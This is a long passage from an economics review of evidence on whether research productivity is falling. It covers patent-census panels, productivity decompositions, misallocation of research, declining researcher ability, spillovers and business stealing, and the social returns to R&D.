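An economist who does not trust a model of survival can instead calculate bounds by giving the missing firms their worst and best plausible outcomes and reporting the range. In the example of the ten firms, the three that disappeared might have closed, or larger companies might have bought them while they were thriving. The group grew by 5% if all three ended with sales of zero, and by 50% if they did as well as the survivors. If records show that one went bankrupt and the other two still had sales of between 100 and 150 each under new owners, the range narrows to between 25% and 35%.

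Bounds show how much missing data could change an estimate, but they are too wide to be useful when too much is missing. Research productivity rose at about 380 of the 1,712 firms in the two-decade sales sample. Among all listed firms that reported research, the true share with a rise could be anywhere from 2.5%, if productivity fell at every firm outside the sample, to 91%, if it rose at all of them. Narrowing this range would require finding out what happened to thousands of companies after they left the database, and many were in it too briefly to show any change between decades.

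Following entry cohorts addresses the selection problem more directly. The economist identifies every firm that began research in a given period and keeps it in the group permanently. A firm that closes counts as having zero sales. If another company buys it, the economist tries to follow its factories and laboratories in the buyer's records. The group's total sales and researchers then give its growth per researcher, including the firms that failed. The method still works when individual firms shrink, as long as the group as a whole grows.

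The final step is to compare groups of firms that began research in different years, measuring each group at the same age. Suppose firms that began research in 1985 grew by 12% a year in their first decade with 100 researchers each, and by 5% a year in their second decade with 200. Firms that began in 1995 also grew by 12% a year in their first decade, but needed 150 researchers each. Following the 1985 group from its first decade to its second gives a 4.8-fold fall in research productivity. Comparing the two groups in their first decades gives a 1.5-fold fall, or about 4% a year, and the fading of early growth spurts doesn't affect this estimate.

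Company accounts are poorly suited to these tests, because a firm's record usually starts when it lists and may end with a bankruptcy, a takeover or a return to private ownership. The Census Bureau's register of employers is better, since it includes young and unlisted firms and can follow a factory when its owner changes. Measuring research is still difficult, because the research surveys miss many small firms in their early years. The payroll measures that Fort and colleagues built could fill part of this gap.

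Group totals also include gains that an average of individual firms leaves out. Olley and Pakes found that productivity in the telephone equipment industry grew faster after deregulation, although the average plant's productivity did not. The industry improved because productive plants expanded while unproductive ones shrank or shut down.

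## Testing for changes in which firms do the research

Telephone equipment production moved to better plants, but research can move towards firms or industries that get less out of each dollar. Average research productivity then falls, which is easy to mistake for a general decline.

Suppose one sector gets 2 patents from every million dollars of research and another gets 0.5. When the first sector does 80% of the research, the average is 1.7 patents per million. If its share falls to 40%, the average drops to 1.1, although neither sector's rate has changed. The research may not have become less valuable either, since a patent on a drug can be worth far more than a patent on one part of a telephone.

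### Splitting a change into its parts

An economist with data on individual firms can divide a change in average research productivity into four parts. The table shows four hypothetical firms, one of which closes and one of which opens.

| Firm | Share of research, earlier | Share of research, later | Patents per $1m, earlier | Patents per $1m, later |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 50% | 30% | 2.0 | 2.2 |
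| B | 30% | 40% | 1.0 | 1.1 |
| C (closes) | 20% | n/a | 0.5 | n/a |
| D (opens) | n/a | 30% | n/a | 0.8 |
| All firms | 100% | 100% | 1.40 | 1.34 |

Let s be a firm's share of research spending and p its patents per million dollars of research spending. P is the average of p weighted by s, which equals total patents divided by total research spending. "Mean" is the midpoint of the earlier and later values.

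| Part | Calculation | In the example |
|---|---|---|
| Within continuing firms | sum of mean s × change in p | +0.115 |
| Between continuing firms | sum of change in s × (mean p − mean P) | −0.178 |
| Entry | sum of s × (p − mean P) for new firms | −0.171 |
| Exit | minus the sum of s × (p − mean P) for firms that left | +0.174 |
| Total change in P | | −0.060 |

Both continuing firms became 10% more productive and the least productive firm closed. Average productivity still fell by 4%, because firm A's share of research shrank and the new firm was less productive than the average firm.

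The result depends on the unit of analysis. With only sector-level data, a shift of research between firms in the same sector counts as a change within that sector. The calculation also counts any firm missing from the later data as an exit, whether the firm closed or the survey stopped sampling it.

### Linking patents to American employers

Fort and colleagues built a panel covering 1977 to 2021 by linking patents to the Census Bureau's register of employers. They compared names and addresses, starting with the full name, city and state and ending with parts of names. When a patent owner matched a firm in only some years, they filled the gaps from the neighbouring years. They linked 92% of American owners' records to a firm, and about 94% of their links agreed with a smaller, very reliable set of matches.

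The share of patents linked to firms fell from 95% to 90% over the period, apparently because more patents went to small firms, which are harder to identify. Missing patents make later research look less productive than it was, so this error biases the results against the main finding.

Because patents vary so much in importance, Fort and colleagues count them in three ways:

- Grants are patents that the Patent Office eventually approved, dated by the year of application because that is closer to the research.
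- External citations are references to a patent in other firms' patents during the five years after its grant. Citations by the same firm do not count, since some of them serve mainly to fence off competitors.
- Breakthroughs are patents whose text differs from earlier patents but resembles later ones. A patent qualifies if it scores in the top 5% of those granted since 1836, after an adjustment for differences between years.

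The data on grants run to 2016, but the data on citations and breakthroughs stop in 2011 because more recent patents have had too little time to influence others.

The panel also shows how much a study of listed companies misses. Compustat firms' share of patents shrank, while their share of breakthroughs fell from 73% at the start to 60% in 1987–91, then recovered to 72% by the end. Lower coverage biases estimates of patents per research dollar only if the missing firms are more or less productive than the rest, because a missing firm's patents and spending are both left out of the calculation.

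### More patents per dollar, except at listed firms

In the census data, patents per inflation-adjusted research dollar rose about 1.5-fold between 1977–81 and 2012–16. Among listed firms, the ratio followed the same path for a decade, then diverged and ended below its starting level. Listed firms' research spending had more than quadrupled by then, while spending in the census data had nearly tripled.

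The fall at listed firms appears only in the plain count of patents. Their citations and breakthroughs per dollar rose, though less than in the census data. There, citations per dollar climbed until the final decade and then levelled off. Breakthroughs per dollar surged during the personal computer and internet boom and then fell back, but still finished above where they started.

The 1.5-fold rise covers only firms that answered the research survey in a given year, although Fort and colleagues describe it as a result for all firms. The survey widened after 1992. If the added firms get more patents per dollar, part of the rise is a between-firm or entry effect. Fort and colleagues do not split the rise into the four parts, so its within-firm share is unknown.

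They do show how much the population of patenting firms has changed. The table gives each sector's percentage share of American patents and breakthroughs.

| Firm's main sector | Patents, 1970s | Patents, 2010s | Breakthroughs, 1970s | Breakthroughs, 2010s |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Manufacturing | 78 | 30 | 73 | 12 |
| Information | 3 | 12 | 7 | 37 |
| Professional services | 2 | 19 | 3 | 19 |
| Wholesale | 3 | 15 | 6 | 15 |
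| Management | 5 | 11 | 3 | 10 |
| Other | 8 | 14 | 8 | 8 |

A study limited to manufacturers therefore covers about one American breakthrough in eight in the 2010s. But some of this shift comes from how firms are classified. Fort and colleagues assign each firm to the sector where it pays the most wages. If a pump maker closes its American factories but keeps its designers and sales staff, its sector changes from manufacturing to wholesale or management, even if its research stays the same. Many American firms have specialised in design and marketing while other firms, often abroad, make the goods.

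Firm size changed less. The share of patents from companies with more than 10,000 workers fell from 58% to 48%. Their share of breakthroughs dropped from 70% to under 60% in the 1990s and then recovered to 67%.

### Comparing firms with their own past

Fort and colleagues estimated the research elasticity of patents with a separate constant for each firm to account for changes in the mix of firms. This way, a firm that always patents little cannot lower the estimate just by joining the sample. They also ran the estimates with the payroll of research laboratories, of professional and management offices, or of the entire firm in place of research spending. The table shows the elasticities for 1977–81 and for the last available period (2012–16 for patents and 2007–11 for the other measures).

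| Research input | Patents | Citations | Breakthroughs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Research spending | 0.27 → 0.51 | 0.31 → 0.43 | 0.16 → 0.38 |
| Laboratory payroll | 0.09 → 0.20 | 0.15 → 0.10 | 0.14 → 0.10 |
| Professional and management payroll | 0.26 → 0.39 | 0.27 → 0.29 | 0.21 → 0.33 |
| Total payroll | 0.46 → 0.62 | 0.41 → 0.50 | 0.47 → 0.76 |
| Research spending, listed firms | 0.37 → 0.45 | 0.41 → 0.40 | 0.38 → 0.55 |

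These figures come from the study's appendix. In the main text, the elasticity of patents with respect to research spending rises from 0.26 to 0.48. The discrepancy is small and does not affect the conclusion. By the appendix figures, a firm that doubled its research stock got 20% more patents in the first period and 42% more in the last. The elasticity is still below 1, so returns to research within the firm are diminishing.

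The laboratory payrolls show why the firm constants are necessary. The number of firms with laboratories grew fivefold, while their average output fell from 4.3 patents a year to 2.9. The newcomers patented less, and without the constants their arrival would have looked like a decline in research productivity.

However, a changing mix can still affect the elasticity itself, despite the constants. Suppose the elasticity is always 0.25 in manufacturing and 0.6 everywhere else. The average, weighted by the patent shares in the sector table, would still rise from 0.33 to 0.50, about two thirds of the increase that Fort and colleagues found. Their regressions pool all sectors, so their estimates can't rule this out. Ando and colleagues reweighted their survey samples to keep the mix of firms comparable and also found a rising elasticity within manufacturing, which makes it less likely that the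 mix explains the whole increase.

The early payroll elasticities may also be too low. The payroll stocks start from zero in 1976, so they grow quickly for the first few years even if a firm's payroll is constant, and the firm's patents then seem not to respond to the growth. Fort and colleagues got similar results when they included a separate effect for each year, which should remove most of this growth because it is common to all firms.

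### Time effects that depend on the unit

The same regressions contain an effect for each five-year period, which measures how much firms patent after accounting for their research. If ideas had become harder for everyone to find, these effects should fall over time. Fort and colleagues find a statistically significant long-term decline in 2 of 18 regressions. Both are for patent grants, one using research spending and the other using total payroll. They describe 15 others as flat, rising or mixed.

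That count is weak evidence for either side, because when the elasticity changes, the time effect no longer measures a change common to all firms. It gives the expected patents of a firm with a research stock of one unit, for example $1,000. Suppose the elasticity rises from 0.25 to 0.5 and the time effect falls by 3, roughly as in the regression with research spending. A firm with a stock of $10 million then gets half as many patents as before, and a firm with $1 billion gets 57% more. Measuring research in single dollars would make the time effect fall by 4.7 with the same data. A better summary would give the change in expected patents for firms of several sizes.

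### From patents to growth

Fort and colleagues then ask whether patents are still associated with growth. They compare each firm's five-year growth in sales per worker with the growth of its patent stock, controlling for firm size, age and period. In 1977–82, ten points of extra growth in the patent stock went with 1.2 points of extra growth in sales per worker. Since then the figure has ranged from 2.3 to 4.7 points, and it was 3.7 in 2012–17. The relationship has not weakened overall, but it has not strengthened steadily since the initial jump.

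They get much smaller coefficients when they use total sales and hold employment growth constant, partly because firms with new ideas also hire. They use these more cautious estimates to calculate how many percentage points of patenting firms' sales growth in each five-year period are associated with patents.

| Period | Total growth | From patents | From employment | Everything else |
|---|---|---|---|---|
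| 1977–82 | −5 | 1 | 9 | −15 |
| 1982–87 | 12 | 4 | 1 | 8 |
| 1987–92 | 27 | 2 | 6 | 19 |
| 1992–97 | 11 | 1 | 5 | 6 |
| 1997–2002 | 15 | 4 | 7 | 4 |
| 2002–07 | 10 | 3 | −1 | 8 |
| 2007–12 | −6 | 2 | −5 | −3 |
| 2012–17 | 6 | 2 | 5 | −1 |

Over the forty years, patents account for just over a quarter of the total. The last column contains growth common to all firms and the effects of size and age. It turned negative after 2007, while the contribution of patents stayed positive. The peak in 1987–92 is partly an artefact, because the census of financial firms only became available in 1992.

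Fort and colleagues find it puzzling that the "From patents" column has no upward trend even though research nearly tripled. Growth per research dollar therefore probably fell even by this measure, as it did in Bloom and colleagues' work.

The idea production function shows how this can happen while patents per dollar rise. Multiplying both sides by A, and setting λ to 1, gives:

new ideas per researcher = α × A^(1−β)

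New ideas per researcher rise as knowledge accumulates whenever β is below 1. In Romer's model, where β is zero, they double each time the stock of ideas doubles. If the stock of patents doubled while patents per unit of research rose 1.5-fold, β is about 0.4. If the stock tripled with the same 1.5-fold rise, β is about 0.6. In both cases research is getting harder in the sense that Bloom and colleagues use, because a constant research effort produces ever slower proportional growth, even though each patent takes less research.

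Fort and colleagues accept that their elasticities predict more patents but not faster growth in patents. They also point to chance, since breakthroughs come in bursts, and to production abroad, which their American sales figures omit.

### Objections to the patent evidence

Patents leave out ideas that firms keep secret or cannot protect. Those ideas might be the ones that drive growth, and they might be getting scarcer. Fort and colleagues reply that the steady link between patents and growth makes this less worrying. The link is reassuring about patented ideas, but it doesn't measure how many unpatented ideas firms are finding.

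Changes in patent law are harder to dismiss. If the Patent Office approves weaker applications, patents per dollar rise without any new ideas. The time effects in the regressions absorb a change that affects all firms equally, but the simple ratio does not adjust for it. If large research firms responded most to easier rules, the elasticity would rise as well. The best evidence against this explanation is again the link between patents and growth, which should have weakened if patents had become worse. Citations and breakthroughs also help, because a trivial patent is unlikely to influence later ones.

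The estimates are also not causal. A company with a successful product may both spend more on research and file more patents on work it has already done. Fort and colleagues argue that this effect could produce a rising elasticity only if it grew stronger over time, which would be hard to reconcile with ideas becoming scarcer. That does not quite follow, because companies might have become more willing to spend windfalls on patenting.

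Fort and colleagues adjust research spending for consumer prices, whereas Bloom and colleagues divide it by the wage of skilled workers. If that wage rises 1% a year faster than prices, the same inflation-adjusted budget buys about 30% fewer researchers after 35 years, and the 1.5-fold rise in patents per dollar becomes a 2.1-fold rise in patents per researcher. Using the same deflator in both studies would therefore widen the gap between their results. Fort and colleagues prefer consumer prices because higher pay may reflect greater skill, and dividing by the wage would leave that added skill out of the measure.

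The market's valuation of patents suggests the opposite. According to an essay in the magazine Asterisk, an earlier version of the study found that the average patent's stock market value had declined, even as breakthroughs per dollar increased. The essay attributes the decline to markets that no longer reward innovative firms with larger market shares. But we would also expect a lower value per patent if the typical patent now contains a smaller advance.

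The common decline in growth could have many explanations. Fort and colleagues suggest that firms may be benefiting less from one another's ideas, possibly because the largest companies have become better at excluding rivals. *AI and the Real Bottlenecks to Growth*, from the Economic Innovation Group, the research organisation where Goldschlag works, adds regulation and the slowdown in labour supply growth since the 1970s. It concludes that many more ideas from AI systems might not raise growth much if these obstacles remain. Ideas becoming harder to find may still play a part, because anything that makes other firms' research less useful to everyone would also appear in the common term.

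Fort and colleagues thank both Bloom and Jones for comments, but neither appears to have published a reply. An OECD essay reviews the wider debate that Bloom and colleagues started and finds considerable agreement that, in the data, progress at a constant percentage rate has tended to require more and more research. The disagreement is mostly about whether to call that a shortage of ideas.

### Research at the wrong firms

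Aggregate research productivity can also fall because research moves to firms that make worse use of it. Lehr (2026), in *Did R&D Misallocation Contribute to Slower Growth?*, tests this for American listed firms from 1975 to 2014. His model gives each firm diminishing returns to research:

inventions = ability × (research input)^γ, with γ between 0 and 1

A firm that faces no obstacles expands its research until the last dollar brings in exactly one dollar of value. Obstacles such as a shortage of finance, or the cost of expanding quickly, make it stop sooner, and a subsidy makes it go further. Lehr calls the gap between the value of the last dollar and its cost a wedge. In his model, it follows that:

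value of inventions ÷ research spending = (1 + wedge) / γ

Without wedges, the ratio on the left would be the same at every firm, so differences in it measure misallocation. Lehr calculates the ratio from research budgets and from how share prices move when a firm receives a patent.

Misallocation can slow progress even when no firm becomes worse at research. In a hypothetical case, two equally able firms share 100 researchers, and γ is 0.5, so each firm's inventions rise with the square root of its staff. With 50 researchers each, the firms produce 14.1 units in total. If one has 90 and the other 10, they produce 12.6, or 11% less, and researchers at the small firm are three times as productive on average as those at the large one.

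Lehr finds large differences that persist for years, which suggests they are more than noise. Taken at face value, they made productivity growth 21% lower than it would have been with no wedges. Since some differences may be unavoidable, he prefers to compare other industries with the life sciences, where the allocation of research was stable. That comparison gives a loss of 11%. The allocation worsened in the 1990s and did not recover. He estimates that this explains 32% of the fall in productivity growth from 1975–90 to 2000–14.

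The main weakness is measurement error, because any mistake in a firm's research spending or in the value of its patents looks like misallocation. A company that keeps its inventions secret, for example, would seem to waste its research. The deterioration also coincides with the boom in technology shares, when prices may have been a poor guide to the value of patents. Lehr tries several corrections, and under the most cautious one misallocation still accounts for about 20% of the slowdown. But his estimates differ considerably between versions of the paper. Lehr (2025) put the loss of growth at 18% instead of 11%, and misallocation's share of the slowdown at 25% instead of 32%.

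It is also unclear what the obstacles are. The wedges are largest at expanding firms and at firms that employ many researchers, possibly because a dominant employer holds back hiring to keep pay down. The wedges have little to do with firms' financial constraints.

Even with no wedges, the firms that profit most from research may not be those that add most to growth. In *Good Rents versus Bad Rents*, Aghion, Bergeaud and colleagues (2025) distinguish between French manufacturers whose large innovations earn them high margins and those that just produce efficiently. They conclude that moving research towards the firms with large innovations would speed up growth.

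### Less able researchers

The mix of researchers can change as well as the mix of firms. The share of American workers who do research has tripled since the 1960s. If the most able people became researchers first, later recruits will on average be less able, and output per researcher will fall even if ideas are as easy to find as ever.

Ekerdt and Wu (2024), in *Self-Selection and the Diminishing Returns of Research*, estimate that the average ability of American researchers fell by 49% between 1960 and 2017. They cannot observe ability, so they infer it from earnings, using a model in which people choose whether to go to college and then whether to do research. Two patterns in earnings support the conclusion that average ability fell. Researchers who leave for other work had been earning less than those who stay, which suggests that people close to choosing other work are less able than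 the average researcher. Researchers' earnings also became more unequal as the profession grew, which would happen if the profession had begun to admit people with a wider range of ability.

Most of the fall comes from the expansion of college education. The share of graduates who do research has declined, which slightly raised researchers' average ability. The 49% figure depends on the assumed shape of the ability distribution, particularly for the decades before 1992, for which the economists have no detailed survey of graduates' work.

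Ekerdt and Wu's 2026 appendix adds more direct evidence. Scientists and engineers in a cohort of young people first surveyed in 1997 had lower test scores than those in a 1979 cohort, with no such change in other occupations. Inventors who received their first patent in the 2010s also collected about 40% fewer citations in their early careers than those who started in the 1980s. This comparison is between inventors who received patents in the same year and field, so citations per research dollar could still have risen overall. They caution that the later inventors may have lacked experience rather than ability, especially if mastering a field now takes longer.

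A decomposition by firm would misclassify this effect. If a pump maker doubles its research staff by hiring less able engineers, its patents per researcher fall, and the decomposition counts this as a decline within the firm. Dividing research spending by the average graduate's wage only partly corrects for this, because that wage reflects the same decline in ability.

The decline in ability stops once the share of people in research stops rising, so counting it as a permanent property of ideas makes β too high. A fall of 49% over 57 years is about 1.2% a year, close to the one-point change in wage growth that Bloom and colleagues tried, which raised r for the whole economy from 0.3 to 0.4. Ekerdt and Wu find a larger effect, with predicted long-run growth 1.85 times as high. The correction is larger when research was growing more slowly. Subtracting 1.2 points from research growth raises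 r by 43% if that growth was 4% a year and by 86% if it was 2.6%. Applying Ekerdt and Wu's factor to the national figure of 0.3 gives an r of a little under 0.6.

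## Separating business stealing and spillovers from a firm's own return

Even a study that covers the right firms and researchers must account for business stealing and spillovers. They can offset each other, so economists have to estimate them separately.

### A market of fixed size

Suppose customers always buy 100 units of a product, and two firms divide those sales in proportion to their research.

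| | A's research | B's research | A's sales | B's sales |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 60 | 40 | 60 | 40 |
| A adds 10% | 66 | 40 | 62.3 | 37.7 |
| A doubles | 120 | 40 | 75 | 25 |
| Both double | 120 | 80 | 60 | 40 |

For small changes, each 1% that A adds to its research raises its sales by 0.4%, so its research elasticity is 0.4. A's managers would rightly see a return. But if both firms double their research, neither sells more than before, so the elasticity for the industry is zero.

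A regression on data from many such markets would still find a return to research. The estimate would be even larger if the regression included a constant for each industry in each year, a common safeguard against coincidence. The regression would then compare each firm only with its direct competitors, and since a firm with 10% more research than its rival always has 10% more sales, the estimated elasticity would be 1. The constants absorb the industry's total research, which lowers the sales each firm gets from its own research.

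Adding the rival's research to the regression solves the problem here. Each 1% that B adds to its research lowers A's sales by 0.4%, which cancels A's gain when both firms spend more. But in real markets, B's research may also produce ideas that A can use. A single coefficient on other firms' research then combines the gain from those ideas with the loss of sales to rivals, and it could be close to zero even if both effects are large.

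### Closeness in technology and in products

Bloom, Schankerman and Van Reenen (2013), in *Identifying technology spillovers and product market rivalry*, separated spillovers from business stealing by using the difference between a firm's technology and its products. A firm learns mainly from firms that work on similar technology and loses customers to firms that sell similar products, and these are often different firms. For example, a pump maker and a jet engine maker may both patent seals and rotor blades without sharing any customers, while makers of gas boilers and electric heat pumps compete for the same houses with quite different technology.

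They measure closeness in technology from the share of each firm's patents in each of the Patent Office's 400 or so technology classes:

closeness of firms i and j = sum of (share of i × share of j) / √(sum of i's squared shares × sum of j's squared shares)

Closeness is 1 for firms with identical patent shares and 0 for firms with no patent class in common. If a pump maker has 80% of its patents in seals and 20% in motors, and another firm has half in each, their closeness is 0.86. To calculate the pump maker's technology pool, the economists multiply every other firm's research stock by that firm's closeness to the pump maker and add up the results. They calculate its product pool the same way, using shares of sales in different industries instead of shares of patents.

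When a firm's technology pool grows, its market value, patents and productivity should all rise. When its product pool grows, its market value should fall, because investors expect it to lose customers or cut its prices. In the basic model its patents and productivity do not change, because losing customers doesn't make its engineers or factories any worse. The firm may spend more on its own research to keep up with its rivals, in which case economists call the firms' research strategic complements, or it may give up part of the market and spend less.

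The original study covered 705 listed American firms from the early 1980s to 2001. Lucking, Bloom and Van Reenen (2019), in *Have R&D Spillovers Declined in the 21st Century?*, extended it to 2015. Their sample grew to 1,985 firms, partly because they matched patents to companies better. The correlation between the two pools in this sample was only 0.43, which leaves enough independent variation to estimate both effects.

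### Using tax credits to test for cause

Firms with similar technology may prosper together for reasons that have nothing to do with each other's research. If demand for electronics jumps, all electronics firms sell more and spend more on research, and the data appear to show a spillover. Both studies therefore look for changes in research that come from the tax system. The tax cost of research, relative to other business expenses, is:

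(1 − credit − tax rate) / (1 − tax rate)

With a tax rate of 30% and a credit of 5%, this is 0.65/0.70, or 0.93, so the credit makes research 7% cheaper. Credits differ between states and years, and the value of the federal credit depends on a firm's own history. The economists use inventors' addresses on patents to estimate how each firm's research is divided among states. They then predict each firm's two pools from the tax costs of the other firms, weighted by closeness. A credit that makes research cheaper for a pump maker's technological neighbours should affect the pump maker only through the neighbours' research.

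The table gives the elasticity of each outcome with respect to each pool. Asterisks mark estimates that are not statistically significant.

| Outcome | Pool | Predicted sign | 2013 study | 2019 study | 2019, with tax instruments |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Market value | Technology | + | 0.381 | 0.324 | 0.102 |
| Market value | Product | − | −0.083 | −0.086 | −0.085 |
| Patents, weighted by citations | Technology | + | 0.417 | 0.284 | 0.269 |
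| Patents, weighted by citations | Product | none | 0.043* | −0.079 | −0.087 |
| Productivity | Technology | + | 0.191 | 0.236 | 0.287 |
| Productivity | Product | none | −0.005* | −0.010* | −0.010* |
| Research per dollar of sales | Technology | either | 0.100* | 0.125 | 0.198 |
| Research per dollar of sales | Product | either | 0.083 | 0.054 | 0.050 |

The signs are mostly as predicted. If every other firm does 10% more research, the pump maker's productivity rises by about 2.3%, while the rivalry effect alone lowers its market value by 0.8%. The exception is that patents fall in the larger sample when rivals do more research. Lucking and colleagues suggest that competition lowers the return on a firm's own research and therefore its incentive to patent. The effects on research spending are small. A 10% larger technology pool goes with about 1.2% more research per dollar of sales, although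 the article's text misplaces the decimal point and gives 12.5%.

The tax instruments substantially change only one estimate, cutting the effect of the technology pool on market value by two thirds. This suggests that much of the original association came from investors favouring whole technologies at once. The effect on productivity remains, and the returns below depend on it.

Distance may account for some of it, however. Lychagin, Pinkse and colleagues (2014), in *Spillovers in Space*, added the geographic closeness of firms' inventors and found that it may matter more than closeness in technology or products. Firms with similar technology often cluster in the same places, where they share a labour market and a state tax credit, so a measure of technological closeness alone will include some of the benefits of being neighbours. The standard measure also errs in the other direction, because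 it treats different technology classes as unrelated however similar they are. When Lucking and colleagues treated classes as related if the same firms often patent in both, the effects of both pools on market value grew by about 60%.

### From coefficients to private and social returns

Two formulas convert these elasticities into the yearly return on one more dollar of research stock:

private return = (output / research stock) × (own elasticity + ½ × rivalry elasticity)

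social return = (output / research stock) × (own elasticity + spillover elasticity)

The own elasticity, η, is the effect of a firm's research on its own productivity. The spillover elasticity is the effect of the technology pool on productivity. The rivalry elasticity is how much a firm's market value falls when the product pool grows. The private return includes the rivalry elasticity because the firm doing the research gains the sales its rivals lose. The social return excludes it because these gains and losses cancel out. The factor of ½ reflects the assumption that half of the rivals' loss comes from lower output and half from lower prices.

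The median firm in the 2019 study had $2.345 of sales for every dollar of research stock, an own elasticity of 0.015, a rivalry elasticity of 0.086 and a spillover elasticity of 0.231. (The last figure comes from a regression without the product pool, which is why it differs slightly from the one in the table.)

| | Private return | Social return |
|---|---|---|
| From the firm's own productivity | 3.5% | 3.5% |
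| From rivals' customers | 10.1% | n/a |
| From other firms' productivity | n/a | 54.2% |
| Total | 13.6% | 57.7% |

The social return is about four times the private return. In the original study, Bloom, Schankerman and Van Reenen estimated a social return of 55.0% and a private return of 20.7%, and concluded that the social return was at least twice the private one. They also found that small firms' research has a lower social return, because small firms tend to work in technological niches where few others can use their results.

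Three quarters of a firm's return on its last dollar of research is taken from its rivals, and nearly all of society's return goes to firms that did not pay for the research. So we can learn very little from a firm's own returns about the value of its research to everyone else.

These totals are rough because the formulas treat all firms as equal in size, research and closeness to one another, and treat the coefficients as causal. The private return also depends heavily on the assumed ½. It would be 3.5% if rivals lost only through lower prices, and 23.7% if they lost only through lower output. Even the central figure of 13.6% looks too low, because it is below the usual obsolescence rate of 15%.

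The usual research elasticity is far below r, and spillovers could account for most of the gap. The own and spillover elasticities sum to about 0.25, meaning that productivity rises by about 0.25% when all firms do 1% more research. That is close to the r of roughly 0.3 for the American economy, though the match may be partly luck.

### Have spillovers changed since the 1980s?

If firms had stopped learning from one another, growth would slow even though each firm's own research worked as well as before. Lucking and colleagues tested for this by letting the elasticities differ between periods.

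| Period | Technology pool on market value | Product pool on market value | Own research on market value | Technology pool on productivity | Own research on productivity |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1985–89 | 0.237 | −0.081 | 0.163 | 0.206 | 0.008 |
| 1990–94 | 0.252 | −0.076 | 0.151 | 0.214 | 0.009 |
| 1995–99 | 0.352 | −0.062 | 0.155 | 0.227 | 0.012 |
| 2000–04 | 0.349 | −0.039 | 0.140 | 0.200 | 0.021 |
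| 2005–09 | 0.251 | −0.075 | 0.119 | 0.197 | 0.018 |
| 2010–15 | 0.223 | −0.095 | 0.102 | 0.196 | 0.017 |

Spillovers to productivity barely changed. During the internet boom, spillovers to market value were about 50% larger and the effect of rivalry was weaker, but both later returned to their earlier levels. Lucking and colleagues attribute these temporary changes to investors' enthusiasm for companies that did a lot of research.

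Investors' valuation of a firm's own research, measured as an elasticity, fell by 37% over the whole period, while the effect of the same research on productivity roughly doubled from a very low starting point. Research helped firms' productivity at least as much as before, but investors expected firms to earn less from it.

On these estimates, the social return was 64% in 1985 and 61% in 2015, while the private return rose from 15% to 18%. The ratio of social to private returns therefore fell from about 4.3 to 3.4. *Have R&D Spillovers Changed?*, an earlier version of the study, reported a rise from 3 to 4, so the direction of any change is uncertain.

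The sample is also poorly suited to detecting recent changes. It includes only firms that had applied for a patent by 2006, and each firm's technological position depends on its patents up to that year. The estimates for 2010–15 therefore omit the newest companies and place the others by what they were inventing years earlier. For example, a pump maker that moved into software in 2008 would still count as a neighbour of other pump makers.

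### What rivals lose to a valuable patent

Research spending is an imprecise measure of competition, because much of it produces nothing that threatens a competitor. In *Technological Innovation, Resource Allocation, and Growth* (2017), Kogan, Papanikolaou and colleagues measured successful inventions instead. They estimated the value of each patent from how its owner's share price moved in the days after the Patent Office announced it. For each year, they divided the total value of each firm's patents by the firm's assets, and did the same for the other firms in its industry. They then followed 15,787 listed firms between 1950 and 2010 to see how they grew afterwards.

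The table shows the five-year change associated with a one-standard-deviation increase in patenting by the firm or by its competitors. The last two columns use patents weighted by citations instead of market value.

| Outcome | Own patents, by value | Competitors' patents, by value | Own patents, by citations | Competitors' patents, by citations |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Profits | +4.6% | −3.8% | +2.5% | +0.1% |
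| Output | +3.2% | −5.1% | +1.9% | +0.2% |
| Buildings and machinery | +3.8% | −3.8% | +1.5% | +0.4% |
| Employment | +2.5% | −2.7% | +1.5% | +1.3% |
| Revenue productivity | +2.4% | −1.7% | +1.0% | +0.3% |

A firm loses sales, profits and staff when its competitors win valuable patents, but not when they win patents that later inventors cite. It may even hire a few more people in the second case. Kogan and colleagues argue that this is because a patent can be worth a great deal to its owner by keeping rivals out, even if the technical advance is small, whereas citations reflect how useful an idea is to others.

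The fall in revenue productivity after competitors win valuable patents probably reflects lower prices rather than less efficient factories.

Adding the columns does not give a net effect, because a standard deviation of a firm's own patenting is a different amount of invention from a standard deviation of its competitors'. The losses may also come from a boom and bust in the industry. Share prices rise in the boom and make patents look more valuable, and the bust then hurts every firm. The regressions control for lasting differences between industries and for economy-wide shocks, but not for a boom and bust in one industry. Citations don't rise and fall with share prices in the same way, so such a cycle could also explain why competitors' cited patents seem harmless.

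### How much growth comes from replacing rivals' products

Most private companies never patent, so *How Destructive is Innovation?* (Garcia-Macia, Hsieh and Klenow, 2019) uses the sizes of firms' job gains and losses as evidence of how they innovate. A firm that takes over a rival's product gains many workers at once and the rival loses many, while a firm that improves its own product grows in small steps.

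They fitted a model of these processes to nearly all private American businesses outside farming between 1983 and 2013. The table shows the percentage of productivity growth from each source, based on the 2018 revision of their working paper.

| Source of growth | 1983–93 | 1993–2003 | 2003–13 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Firms improving their own products | 59.1 | 63.5 | 72.7 |
| Firms replacing other firms' products | 27.5 | 27.9 | 22.7 |
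| Entirely new products | 13.4 | 8.6 | 4.6 |
| Productivity growth per year | 1.66% | 2.30% | 1.32% |

The table's figure of about a quarter understates how much of a typical firm's growth comes at its rivals' expense, because the table divides up the growth of the economy, which counts only the improvement in each product. In the first decade the average improvement was 7.5%. A firm that replaces a rival's pump with one that is 7.5% better takes over all of that pump's sales. If those sales were $10 million, the firm's sales grow by more than $10 million, while customers gain less than $1 million in value. Even a firm that improves its own pump by 7.5% sells about 24% more in this model, mostly to customers who would otherwise have bought something else.

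The model is limited by its assumption that improvements are equally large on average whether a firm makes them to its own products or to another firm's. It also understates the share of job creation from firms that grew less than threefold, which was 36% in the 2003–13 data but 21% in the model. Since small job gains are the sign of firms improving their own products, Garcia-Macia and colleagues may still be overstating how often firms replace one another's products.

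By their estimates, replacement has become rarer. In the first decade, a product had a 31% chance of being replaced by another firm's version within five years, or about 7% a year. In the last decade, the chance was 23%, or about 5% a year. Productivity growth fell by 0.34 percentage points between those decades. About half of the fall came from less replacement and the other half from fewer new products, while firms kept improving their own products at much the same pace.

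### Working back from national growth

Estimates built up from individual firms depend on measuring all the links between them. Jones and Summers (2022), in *A Calculation of the Social Returns to Innovation*, start from national totals instead, where gains at another American firm's expense cancel out and spillovers within the country are already included. Imagine that the country stops all research for one year. It saves a year's research spending, but misses a year's growth, and output is lower in every later year as a result. The benefit of each research dollar is therefore:

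benefit per dollar = (growth rate / discount rate) / research spending as a share of GDP

If output per person grows by 1.8% a year, the discount rate is 5% and research takes 2.7% of GDP, each dollar spent on research yields (0.018/0.05)/0.027, or about $13, of benefit.

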